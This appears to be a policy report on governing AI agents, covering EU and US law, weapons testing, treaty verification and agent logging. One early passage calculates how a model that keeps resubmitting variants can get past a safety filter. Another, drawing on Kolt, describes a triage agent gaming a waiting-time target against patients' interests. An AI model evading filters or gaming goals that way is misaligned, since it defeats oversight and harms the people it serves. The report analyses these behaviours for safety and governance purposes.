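When researchers change only the model, they learn how different models use the same freedom. AISI's eight models ranged from 0% to 60% in identical exercises. But none of those agents had to ask a person before acting, so by Feng and colleagues' definition they were all equally autonomous. A customer could not tell from a good score how many decisions people will make once the model is running in a product.

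Changing an agent's permissions, tools or instructions shows their effects. In the invoice example, changing only the permission rule reduces the number of human decisions from 40 to none. But the rule does not determine everything the agent will do. Even when no approval is required, one model may stop to ask the bookkeeper about a doubtful invoice, while another may pay it.

The two also affect each other. Suppose a filter stops 99 of every 100 harmful tool calls. With this filter, a model that attempts one harmful call in 60% of its runs would succeed in 0.6% of them. Without a filter, a model that attempts one in only 1% of its runs would succeed in 1%. On these numbers, the worse model with a filter is slightly safer than the better model without one.

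That holds only if the model stops after one refusal. A model that keeps trying might submit 100 variations in a run. If the filter has an independent 1% chance of missing each one, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. If the scaffold pauses the run and calls a person after three blocked attempts, the chance that one gets through before the pause falls to about 3%.

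Under that last rule, the amount of human involvement depends on both the model and the scaffold. A model that seldom proposes a forbidden action could work all day without anyone looking, while another model in the same scaffold with the same settings might need a person every few minutes.

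## How civil AI law divides duties among developers, providers and deployers

An agent's model and scaffold often come from different companies, and a third organisation deploys the agent. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, gives each organisation separate duties.

Suppose one company, the developer, trains a general-purpose language model. A second, the agent company, uses it to build an agent for emergency departments. The agent reads patients' records and the receptionist's notes, ranks waiting patients by urgency, and books blood tests and scans. A public hospital buys the agent, and a triage nurse supervises it.

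Under the Act, the agent company is the provider of an AI system because it sells the agent under its own name. The hospital is the deployer because it uses the agent in its work. The developer is the provider of a general-purpose model, which the Act covers under separate rules.

### Who owes what for a triage agent

| Party | Main duties under the Act |
|---|---|
| Developer | Document the model, tell companies that build on it what it can and cannot do, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the training data |
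| Developer of a model with "systemic risk" | Also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce large-scale risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft |
| Agent company | Manage the agent's risks, check its data, build in logging and human oversight, make it accurate enough for its purpose, assess all this before sale and monitor the agent afterwards |
| Hospital | Follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, watch for problems, keep the logs, tell patients about the agent, and assess its effect on their rights |

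The developer's duties apply regardless of what other companies build on the model. Whether the stricter duties apply depends mainly on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (ten trillion trillion). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the European Commission can also designate smaller models as posing systemic risk.

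The agent company's duties depend on what the agent is for. The Act lists emergency patient triage among its high-risk uses. If the company sold almost the same agent, with an identical model, for writing appointment letters, it would probably avoid nearly all the duties in its row of the table.

The Act splits human oversight between the agent company and the hospital. The agent company must design the agent so that the nurse can understand its limits, interpret its rankings, overrule them and stop it. The hospital must choose people with the training and authority to do this, and support them. But the Act doesn't require the nurse to approve each ranking, and it sets no limit on how many patients one nurse may oversee. The agent company could set a limit in its instructions, which the hospital would have to follow, but a company selling labour-saving software has little reason to set one.

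The Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever builds them. The drones and targeting software discussed earlier are therefore exempt. A triage agent made only for army field hospitals could be exempt too, but the Act covers one on sale to civilian hospitals even if an army also buys it.

### When the hospital becomes a provider

A hospital can take on the agent company's duties if it rebrands the agent, substantially modifies it, or uses it for a high-risk purpose (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*).

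| What the hospital does | Its likely role |
|---|---|
| Uses the triage agent as instructed | Deployer |
| Changes a setting that the agent company planned for and assessed | Deployer |
| Puts its own name on the agent | Provider |
| Lets the agent send patients home, which the agent company never assessed | Provider, if this changes the agent's purpose or affects its compliance |
| Uses a general office agent to rank emergency patients | Provider |

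The situation in the last row is the easiest to end up in, because the hospital need not write any code. The maker of the office agent normally has to give the new provider the information and technical access it needs, unless the maker clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance. In that case, a small hospital could owe all of a provider's duties without having the documents to fulfil them.

Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A hospital that trained a large model further on its own records would use far less. But the retraining could still count as a substantial modification of the agent, which would make the hospital the provider of the agent but not of the model.

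### What applies in December 2026

The high-risk duties do not bind anyone yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's briefing *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The law moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is now 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

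The triage agent could belong to both groups. Triage is on the stand-alone list, but software that guides treatment often counts as a medical device, and Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* lists medical devices under the 2028 date. A cautious agent company would plan for the earlier date.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. So for now, the developer is the only one of the three with extensive duties under the Act, even though the agent company and the hospital make most of the choices that affect patients. Both must still follow medical-device, data-protection and negligence law.

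Lawmakers delayed the high-risk rules partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of the standards, on quality management, in October 2026. A company that follows such a standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Without the remaining standards, the agent company has to work out for itself what "accurate enough" means for triage. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the amendments only delayed the rules and left excessive demands on high-risk systems in place.

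### California's rules start with the model

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. SB 53 and New York's similar RAISE Act place duties only on model developers, according to CSIS. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* says three US states have laws of this kind.

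In the hospital example, SB 53 would require nothing of the agent company or the hospital. It would not address a badly ranked patient, because it defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. But it could require the developer to explain how it keeps the model from helping someone build a biological weapon. The agent company and the hospital would struggle to find that ability in the model, let alone remove it.

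The main argument for rules that start with the model is that, without them, every company using it would have to block a dangerous ability separately. Regulators would also have few developers to supervise. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment, 2025) puts the number of American firms at the frontier at five to ten, while hospitals number in the thousands. Developers can also act before anyone else has the model, which matters because some of the most worrying traits, such as a tendency to deceive, may arise during training, and users have little ability to detect them.

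Compute is a convenient way to decide which models to cover. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* gives three reasons: compute is fairly easy to measure, it correlates strongly with capability among models of the same type, and a high threshold exempts small developers. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute only as a first filter. Models above the threshold would undergo tests and a risk assessment, whose results would help determine which safeguards they need.

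### Most Claude models fall below the line

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. These include models that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a company clarification reported in a forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). SB 53 also counts the later stages, so most of the year's Claude models appear to fall below its threshold.

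Anthropic probably still falls under SB 53, because "most" allows for some larger models, and one model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. But the law requires a release report only for models above the threshold. If the developer in the hospital example sold the agent company a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, SB 53 would not require a report on that model, however capable it was.

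Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs alone could miss capable models and had already kept an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, outside the rules. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that he expects a lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently. This makes his admission more credible, since a company seeking lighter rules would have had reason to stay silent.

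The disclosure weakens the threshold much more than it weakens the case for regulating developers, who are still few and can still act before anyone else. The assumption that the most capable models are the ones that took the most compute no longer holds. Part of the reason is reinforcement learning, a later training stage in which a model learns from feedback on its attempts at tasks. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage, does not reflect this later learning. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index.

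Lawmakers could lower the threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the EU's figure, but it would then cover many more models. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that figure by the end of 2028. A lower threshold would also go out of date. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁵ in about two years, and regulators would have to lower the threshold again.

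What counts toward the compute threshold is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether to include the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data or to repeat part of a failed run. They also ask whether, if a model above the threshold invents a more efficient design, a model built to that design should be covered too. Developers near the threshold would have a reason to prefer answers that kept them below it.

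A law could instead cover models that show dangerous abilities in tests. But as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, developers would then have less reason to look for such abilities, because finding one would trigger legal duties.

### Regulating the developing company as a whole

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced AI. It would cover how the company behaves as well as what its models can do. They think AI services are more like a bank's products than like drugs. Regulators can approve a drug once because it does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's product can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the bank.

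Some risks do not come from any particular model. A spy might steal a developer's training methods, or an employee might sabotage its safety systems. Dozens of small models working together might be as dangerous as a large one, although each is below the compute threshold. A company-level rule also avoids having to define a "new" model. The company would regularly report major new abilities in anything it trains, stores or runs, whether they came from retraining a model or from a better scaffold.

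In the hospital example, such a rule could cover weak security at the developer that let an intruder tamper with the model behind the triage agent. It would still apply if the developer learned to train the model with a tenth of the compute, as long as its total spending stayed high. It would not cover the hospital or the agent company, which is probably far too small. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept this because their proposal addresses only frontier risks.

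They are wary of rules based on use, such as the high-risk part of the EU Act. Their main example is a Texas bill, HB 1709, that would have required impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to jobs and services. They argue that a business advertising a job on social media might have had to write an assessment because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This is a good objection to vague categories, but it has less force against the EU's entry for emergency triage, which names one specific use with an obvious danger.

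Companies might try to split their spending among subsidiaries to stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that so few firms are at the frontier that such tricks would be easy to spot. They admit they have no good answer to cheap but dangerous models from smaller developers.

Later proposals consider both the developer's size and the model. Anthropic (2026) recommended in June that US rules cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and also either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A draft bill in the House of Representatives would cover frontier-model developers with more than $50 million in revenue, with a second category for those above $500 million, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion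 Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. Under a separate bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2026), licensed outside organisations would assess the largest developers' governance and handling of risk. Revenue and spending tests exempt start-ups, but they would also exempt a start-up with an unusually efficient and dangerous model.

### Rules written for agents

Singapore starts instead with the organisation that uses the agent. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, launched the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's tools and access before they use it, decide which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor the agent, and train the people who work with it. It applies whether an organisation builds its own agents or buys them. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces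 New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do.

A hospital that followed this advice might let the agent book blood tests but require the nurse's approval before it cancelled anyone's scan. It would also question whether a triage agent needed access to the payroll. Neither SB 53 nor a company-level rule would deal with these permissions. The framework would help less with a flaw in the model, such as a tendency to underrate chest pain in women. The hospital could find such a flaw only by testing for it, and could not repair the model. A hospital that ignored the framework would face no penalty for that alone.

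Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, draws on the much older law and economics of people who act for others, such as brokers and company directors. In Kolt's example, a user tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website. The instruction does not specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should check with the user, or whether it may hand work to another agent. Human agents raise the same problems, which Kolt groups under information, authority, loyalty and delegation.

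Suppose the hospital tells the triage agent to reduce the average waiting time. The agent could do this by moving patients with quick, minor complaints ahead of slower, more serious cases. It would be loyal to the hospital's instruction but not to the patients, and the nurse might not see why the order had changed. Kolt's approach is good at identifying such failures, which a check on accuracy or permissions could easily miss.

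Kolt is less optimistic about the usual remedies. An employer can pay, watch or punish a human agent, but these methods may not work on software that acts very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents more visible and to settle who is liable for them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) objects that this work does not explain how to implement its ideals technically. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out that such approaches depend heavily on common law, the judge-made tradition of England and the United States, and leave out other legal systems. This second limitation matters more for a European hospital, because most EU countries have civil-law systems and their courts could not simply adopt Kolt's rules.

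OpenAI's December 2023 white paper, *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, was an early attempt to divide responsibility for agents. It distinguished the model developer, the "system deployer" that builds and runs the agent, and the user who gives it a goal. OpenAI's deployer is roughly the EU's provider, so if a hospital's contract gives duties to "the deployer", it could mean the company that built the agent or the hospital that uses it, depending on which definition the lawyers had in mind.

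The white paper suggested practices such as testing whether an agent suits its task, requiring approval for consequential actions, and keeping the ability to shut it down. It also held that at least one human party should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm. In the hospital, these practices would identify an agent that nobody could switch off. But "the user" could mean the nurse who works with the agent or the managers who decided how many patients the nurse oversees. The practices were also voluntary, and the paper left open how to divide accountability when several parties contributed to a harm. The EU Act is clearer about the hospital because it makes the organisation responsible for choosing and supporting the people who oversee the system.

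### When everyone complies and the patient still waits

A man arrives at the emergency department with mild chest pain, and a nurse takes blood to test for heart damage. The hospital's laboratory software leaves the result field blank until the result is ready. The AI agent that ranks patients processes the blank as if nothing abnormal had been found and puts him near the bottom of the list. The triage nurse reads "no abnormal results" on the screen and agrees with the ranking.

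The developer, the agent company and the hospital can each produce evidence that they did their duty. The developer had documented what the model could and could not do. The agent company had tested the agent on thousands of records, all of them complete, and had listed the laboratory software as compatible. The hospital had connected the two as instructed and put a trained nurse in charge.

A regulator could reply, probably rightly in this case, that the agent company should have tested blank fields, because the Act requires providers to deal with foreseeable risks. That argument gets harder to make as the number of software combinations grows. If the agent works with ten kinds of laboratory software, eight record systems and five versions of the model, there are 400 combinations, and each hospital may add its own settings.

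Small errors also add up. Suppose the model misreads one record in 100, the scaffold leaves out an important fact in one in 100, and the hospital's data are wrong in one in 100. If the errors are independent, at least one affects about 3% of the rankings (1 − 0.99³). In a department with 200 patients a day, that is about six rankings a day, compared with two if only one party made errors, even though every party has met a 1% standard.

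One remedy is to make a single party responsible for the combination, much as Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes one company responsible for how a self-driving car performs. The agent company is the natural choice, since it picks the model and decides which hospital software to support. The EU Act partly does this by making the agent company responsible for the whole high-risk system and requiring a written agreement under which suppliers, including the developer, provide the information and access it needs. An agent company responsible for every installation would probably raise its prices and support fewer combinations, and a rural hospital with old laboratory software might find no company willing to sell to it.

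Another option is to test the complete arrangement at each hospital before it goes live. A trial run with pending blood tests would have exposed the blank field. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the Commission an estimate that complying with the Act costs between €23,850 and €40,400 for certain high-risk systems. Suppose each hospital's test cost €30,000, which is within that range. Over the first year, that would be about 21 cents per patient at a hospital with 400 emergency patients a day, and €4.11 at one with 20. The smaller hospital might decide to do without the agent or, worse, to use a general chatbot unofficially.

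A national health service could reduce this cost by testing the most common combinations once and publishing the results. Small hospitals would then only have to check that their combination matched a tested one. They would lose some freedom to choose their software, and somebody would have to repeat the tests after each important update.

Compensation law can help a patient who is injured despite these precautions. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply a revised Product Liability Directive that covers software. The patient has to prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the agent company was careless. A court can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively difficult to prove. If several companies are liable, the patient can claim the full amount from any of them. A hospital that only uses the agent would not normally count as its manufacturer,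 but it could still face a negligence claim under national law.

Product liability would not cover every failure of a combination, because a court might find that the agent was as safe as people were entitled to expect. Lawmakers could instead make the agent company or its insurer pay whenever the agent contributes to an injury. Patients would then not have to argue about whether the agent was defective, but the rule would be expensive in emergency medicine, where many patients come to harm even when everyone acts correctly. Insurers would need a way to distinguish the agent's contribution from the effects of the illness, and their uncertainty would raise the price a small hospital pays for the agent.

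## Testing and inspecting a system whose parts change

The main practical objection to rules on whole systems is that nobody can say exactly where such a system ends, and every update to one part creates a system that nobody has tested. The triage agent could run in 400 combinations. The number of combinations grows in the same way for weapon systems, and armies also face an enemy who changes the conditions on purpose.

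### How many trials one combination needs

Suppose an army wants to show that a drone and its targeting software attack the wrong object in fewer than 1 in 1,000 strikes. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3,000 trials. Testers who see no failures in about 3,000 trials can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If they see one failure, they need about 4,700 trials in total.

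That standard is not especially strict. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, about ten of the Hornets that Ukraine reportedly launched in three months would have hit the wrong target.

Now suppose the army has three recognition models, four cameras, five kinds of drone, and three states of the data link (working, intermittent and cut). These invented numbers make 180 combinations. Testing all of them would take 540,000 trials, or almost 15 years at 100 a day. If the supplier then updates one of the models, 60 combinations change, and retesting them takes almost five years, during which the supplier will issue many more updates.

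Even these totals hold only if the trials resemble the war. If the drone flies 3,000 times over the same range at the same parked tank, the testers learn mostly how it handles that tank, and little about how it would handle decoys or a tank covered in branches.

### Cutting the number down

The objection is weaker than the arithmetic suggests, because an army doesn't have to test every combination from scratch.

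| What the army tests | Trials | Time at 100 a day |
|---|---|---|
| All 180 combinations | 540,000 | Almost 15 years |
| The 60 combinations that one model update affects | 180,000 | Almost 5 years |
| 15 items separately, each to 1 in 1,000 | 45,000 | 15 months |
| 15 items separately, each to 1 in 4,000 | 180,000 | Almost 5 years |
| Six named configurations | 18,000 | 6 months |

Testing the models, cameras, drones and link states separately leaves 15 items to test, because their numbers are added instead of multiplied. But each strike depends on four of these items at once. If each causes a failure in just under 1 in 1,000 strikes, the whole system could fail in almost 4 in 1,000. To keep the total below 1 in 1,000, testers would have to show that each item causes a failure in fewer than 1 in 4,000 strikes, which takes about 12,000 trials per item.

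Many of those trials don't require launching a drone, though. A recognition model can process 12,000 recorded scenes overnight, so the army could recheck an updated model by the next morning.

Testing each part separately misses failures in how parts work together, like the blank laboratory result that the triage agent treated as normal. An army can reduce such failures by limiting how parts may be joined. For example, the drone could reject any target message that has an empty field or a position more than 60 seconds old. Testers can check that rule directly, and a mismatch between two programs then causes the drone to reject the message instead of striking. The rule won't catch a complete, recent message that describes a bus as a troop carrier.

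Another option is to approve only named configurations. The army picks six combinations it intends to use, tests those, and sets the drone not to arm unless the version numbers of its software and of the headquarters software are on the list. This also answers much of the complaint that a whole system has no boundary. Legislators don't have to find the boundary, because the army has to declare it when it asks for approval, and anything it leaves off the list is not approved. The drawback is less flexibility, since a brigade that loses its usual cameras in a war couldn't simply plug in an ally's.

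Armies can also restrict use to the conditions they tested, as Britain does with self-driving cars. If they tested the drone only in daylight and over open country, its software can use a clock and a map boundary to confine it to those conditions. Software can't as easily detect other changes, such as the enemy painting its tanks differently.

That leaves monitoring after fielding, which detects large problems much better than small ones. If an update raises the failure rate to 1 in 50, there is a 95% chance of at least one failure within about 150 strikes. At 1 in 1,000, the chance of at least one failure in 500 strikes is only 39%. An army could give each update to a few units first and compare results, but every failure found this way is a real attack on the wrong object. The army also has to notice the failure, which is hard when the drone has blown up and nobody can reach the site.

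### What triggers a new check

Slowing every update would be a mistake. The Department of Defense's directive requires testers to confirm that a weapon's autonomy algorithms can be reprogrammed rapidly, so that the services can correct unintended behaviour once they discover it. If each correction had to wait five years for tests, weapons in the field would keep a known fault for that time. It is more useful to decide which checks each type of change needs.

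The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets several levels of retesting for changes made after a weapon's initial operational testing. Any change requires enough retesting, with automated tools where feasible, to ensure that critical safety features still work. Testers also look for new "operating states", meaning new conditions the weapon can be in, and the Pentagon's operational testing office may require additional tests for each. If an update changes how the weapon moves between states, the office may require a test of the whole system.

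Suppose a drone used to return home when it lost contact, and an update lets it search for targets instead. The drone may already have had a search mode, and its recognition model may be identical. The new transition from "link lost" to "search for targets" turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, and a test that compared only the models would miss it.

The highest level of review is renewed senior approval, for changes that the earlier approval doesn't cover. Whether a change needs it therefore depends largely on how broadly the service worded its first request. Approval for "recognition of armoured vehicles" would cover many more updates than approval for version 4.2 of a particular model. Whether a hospital has substantially modified an agent under EU law is a similar question of degree.

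The directive separately requires a legal review whenever a service intends to acquire or modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. For many other countries, that duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I. When states that have joined the protocol study, develop, acquire or adopt a new weapon, means or method of warfare, they must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't specify when an update makes a weapon "new". States carry out the reviews themselves and need not publish them.

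UN delegates tried to fill that gap. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS advised states to review any modification with "a significant impact" on how an autonomous weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its expected effects. This test depends on what a change does rather than how many lines of code it involves, so it would cover a one-line change to the target list but not a large update to the battery software. But the draft said only that states "should" carry out these reviews, and it left each state to judge what was significant. Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted the section to form the basis for legal rules, and reminded delegates in March that Article 36 already makes weapons reviews an obligation.

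By 3 September the draft used "must". The United Nations transcript of that afternoon records the United States saying that it could not accept the clause on modifications. The United Kingdom made the more technical objection that the clause addressed whether the modification complied with the laws of war, when the real issue is whether the modified weapon can still be used in compliance with them. This seems right, because it makes no sense to ask whether a new image filter, for example, is lawful by itself.

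Brazil called the paragraph "absolutely central" and recalled an earlier American suggestion about substantial changes to the circumstances in which forces can lawfully use a weapon. That would have been a reasonable test, because if a new model can no longer tell buses from troop carriers at night, those circumstances have changed even though the weapon's purpose has not.

Türkiye, which has not joined the protocol, objected to language taken from Article 36. The next day it stated for the record that each state conducts legal reviews according to its own obligations, the United Nations transcript shows.

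The same negotiations weakened the standards that a test might apply. *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'* (Yu, 2026) summarizes a Washington Post article based on anonymous sources. They said that in the last 15 hours of the talks, American and Russian diplomats led the removal of language requiring "predictable and reliable" operation. They also said that each country brought about ten legal experts to a closed meeting, nearly twice as many people as other delegations. Neither government responded to the newspaper. Without such a requirement, a state could conduct every test the report recommends and still field a weapon that did badly in them.

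### Does an update to the command network count?

Suppose headquarters installs a new recognition model in its targeting software. Analysts still approve every vehicle, and nobody touches the drones.

Under the Pentagon's directive, the answer depends on whether officials treat the headquarters software as part of the weapon system. If they do, the update requires retesting and a legal review, but not senior approval, because an operator still selects each target. If they treat it as a separate planning tool, the directive requires nothing. The UN draft clause would not apply either, since it covers only autonomous weapons and a person determines the target here. A state bound by Article 36 might consider the software a new means of warfare or merely an improvement to an old one. A military could therefore install, without any of these checks, an update that affects every strike in a campaign.

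The update might also remove the approval step. If the software and drones count as one weapon, the Pentagon would then have to treat the update as a conversion from semi-autonomous to autonomous, which needs senior approval. Under the UN definition, the combination would become an autonomous weapon, so the general paragraph on legal reviews would apply. The case for an Article 36 review would also be much stronger, because the army would be adopting a new way of choosing whom to attack. But a service that classed the software as a planning tool could still argue that no weapon had changed.

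The wording that the UN group finally adopted makes it harder to exclude the network from what counts as the weapon. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari's post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, quotes the wording as covering weapons and components "operating together". Sari argues that this is looser than the earlier "functionally integrated". For example, a weather station can supply a missile battery with data, but the battery can fire without it. The station was not part of the weapon under the old wording, but its status is less clear now.

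Parts of a network can also swap roles. One sensor may find a target, another confirm it, and whichever drone is nearest attack it. Fifty sensors, three analysis programs and 200 drones can form 30,000 different chains containing one of each. Sari concludes that it may not be possible to determine in advance which combination counts as the weapon, and that equipment that isn't itself a weapon might need an Article 36 review because it *may* contribute to an attack. Sari doesn't think this breadth is necessarily a flaw, but it isn't clear that governments intended it.

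No lawyer could review 30,000 chains, but an army could review the rules the network uses to form them, such as which sensors may confirm a target and how recent their data must be. It would then repeat the review whenever it changed those rules or a program that picks targets. The weather station would not require a new review, but the new recognition model would, even while analysts approve its choices.

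### Writing the trigger into the contract

An army can only check updates it knows about, and a supplier may change a model without announcing it, so the purchase is important. A 2026 report from SIPRI examines how states are changing military procurement to adopt AI faster. UNODA's summary describes procurement as the phase in which armies specify how people and machines will interact, conduct legal reviews, and carry out assurance (gathering evidence that a system does what it should). The SIPRI report argues that states should use the changes they are already making to put their legal obligations and their promises on responsible AI into practice.

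A contract could oblige the supplier to announce every change to a model that affects targeting, rerun an agreed set of tests, and keep the previous version so the army can go back to it. Unlike the UN text, these terms would bind the supplier directly. The army could get them most easily before signing, while it still has a choice of suppliers.

Faster purchasing could also leave too little time for checks. The Pentagon's procedures for AI-assisted software development took effect on 8 September 2026 (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). If AI helps programmers produce updates several times as fast, testers will need to automate their own work to keep up.

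### Why inspecting a drone cannot verify a treaty

An army testing its own weapons can look inside them, but a treaty partner usually can't. Gubrud and Altmann (2013) explain why this matters so much for autonomy in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, a working paper for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control.

Inspectors could verify a ban on all uncrewed armed vehicles fairly easily, because most of them have no room for a crew. A treaty that allows remote control but bans autonomous attacks is much harder to check. A permitted drone may already find, track and prioritise targets, then wait for a person's signal to attack. Making it fully autonomous could be "as simple as throwing a (software) switch". Gubrud and Altmann consider it virtually impossible to verify that software contains no such option, and expect states to reject any attempt to do so as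 far too intrusive. Türkiye's refusal to share source code suggests they were right about how states would react.

Even full access to the code would not settle the matter, because a state could show inspectors one version and install another the next day. The switch might also be at headquarters, in which case inspectors would not find it on the drone.

Gubrud and Altmann took some hope from the extensive testing that effective autonomous weapons need, because it is hard to hide. Their argument was more convincing in 2013 than it is now. Armies now use AI guidance in combat every day, and an observer who watches a drone find and hit a tank can't see whether a person chose the tank.

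### Sealed records of each engagement

Their alternative is to stop looking for autonomy in the machine and check afterwards whether a person controlled a particular attack. It works like this:

1. The operator's console records the video and data the operator saw, the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the commander. Both might need physical keys to use the weapon.
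2. The state keeps the part of this record from just before the attack up to the command. A device on the console stores a hash of it, a short code computed from the data, together with the time. If anyone later changes a single bit of the record, the hash no longer matches.
3. The console sends the hash and time to a second device on the weapon, which separately logs when the weapon fired.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation regularly visit to download the hashes and check the devices, which Gubrud and Altmann call "glass boxes" because their design is public.
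5. If there is good evidence of an illegal autonomous attack, the organisation asks for the record and compares it with the hash.

If the console logged a command at 14:03:12 and the drone fired at 14:03:40, that sequence is at least consistent with human control. If the drone fired at 14:03:05, that command can't have caused it. Foreigners can't learn anything about tactics or technology from the hashes alone, so a state could give them thousands of hashes and disclose only the few records in dispute.

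The scheme has serious weaknesses, some of which its designers acknowledge. They call it a conceptual sketch, admit that it is difficult to prove that a particular person gave a command, and expect weapons of strategic importance to need stronger measures. It also depends on states accepting inspections and registering every remotely operated weapon, because an unregistered drone would leave no record.

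Loitering munitions are a bigger problem today than in 2013. The device in the weapon is supposed to receive the hash immediately after the engagement, but a Hornet drone has destroyed itself by then. The console's record alone could not show that the drone hit the vehicle the operator had marked.

A hash also proves only that nobody altered the record later. A state could feed the device false material from the start, and AI can now generate a convincing video of an operator at a console. Faking a video at the moment of every attack would take some effort, but a state that had decided to cheat might do it.

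A person may approve an attack without meaningfully reviewing it. After a 20-second check, the record would still show that a person pressed the button. To address this, Gubrud and Altmann would require the commander to have enough information to judge a target "without relying on machine assessment, target recognition or preprocessing of raw data". Most attacks planned with Maven would probably fail this strict standard. Even without it, the records would help investigators spot rushed approvals.

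No major power is close to accepting such a treaty, but a country could adopt most of the scheme alone, with its own auditors or a parliamentary committee holding the hashes. This would make it harder for an army to rewrite the record of a bad strike, though it would not reassure the country's enemies. The US Senate's draft requirement for records of target selection would be a natural place to start.

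### Identifiers and logs for software agents

Civilian agents raise a similar problem, because a bank that receives a payment order can't see whether a person or an agent sent it, or which version of the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) examines three remedies: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier shows people and programs that they are dealing with an agent, and can point to further information, such as who is responsible for it. A log records what the agent received and did.

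The bookkeeping agent's identifier might name the model, the scaffold version, and the company whose account the agent uses. If one version turned out to pay invoices twice, banks could refuse its orders and accept those from other versions. Without identifiers, they would have to block every agent or none. In the hospital, a log of the triage agent's inputs would show the blank laboratory field, so investigators could trace the error to the connection between two programs instead of guessing which company's product had failed.

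Software agents are easier to record than drones because they aren't destroyed in use, and their tool calls already pass through software that can keep a copy. Their logs are also more sensitive. A complete log of a triage agent contains copies of thousands of medical records, so somebody has to decide who holds it and for how long. Sealing the log with a hash, as in the weapons scheme, would let the hospital keep the data while a regulator held the hash to check for tampering.

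Identifiers work worst against people who mean harm, because someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer can leave the identifier off or copy another agent's. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies that rent out computing power or provide tools could help. For instance, a bank could require a verified identifier before letting any agent move money, so an agent without one would be of little use for stealing it.

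For now, customers often lack even basic information about the agents on sale. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng, Wei and colleagues (2026) examined public information on 30 prominent agents and wrote to their developers. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23. Some developers may have tested more than they published, and some may have disclosed more since. But for most of these products, a hospital that wanted to approve a named configuration would first have to ask the seller what tests anyone had run.
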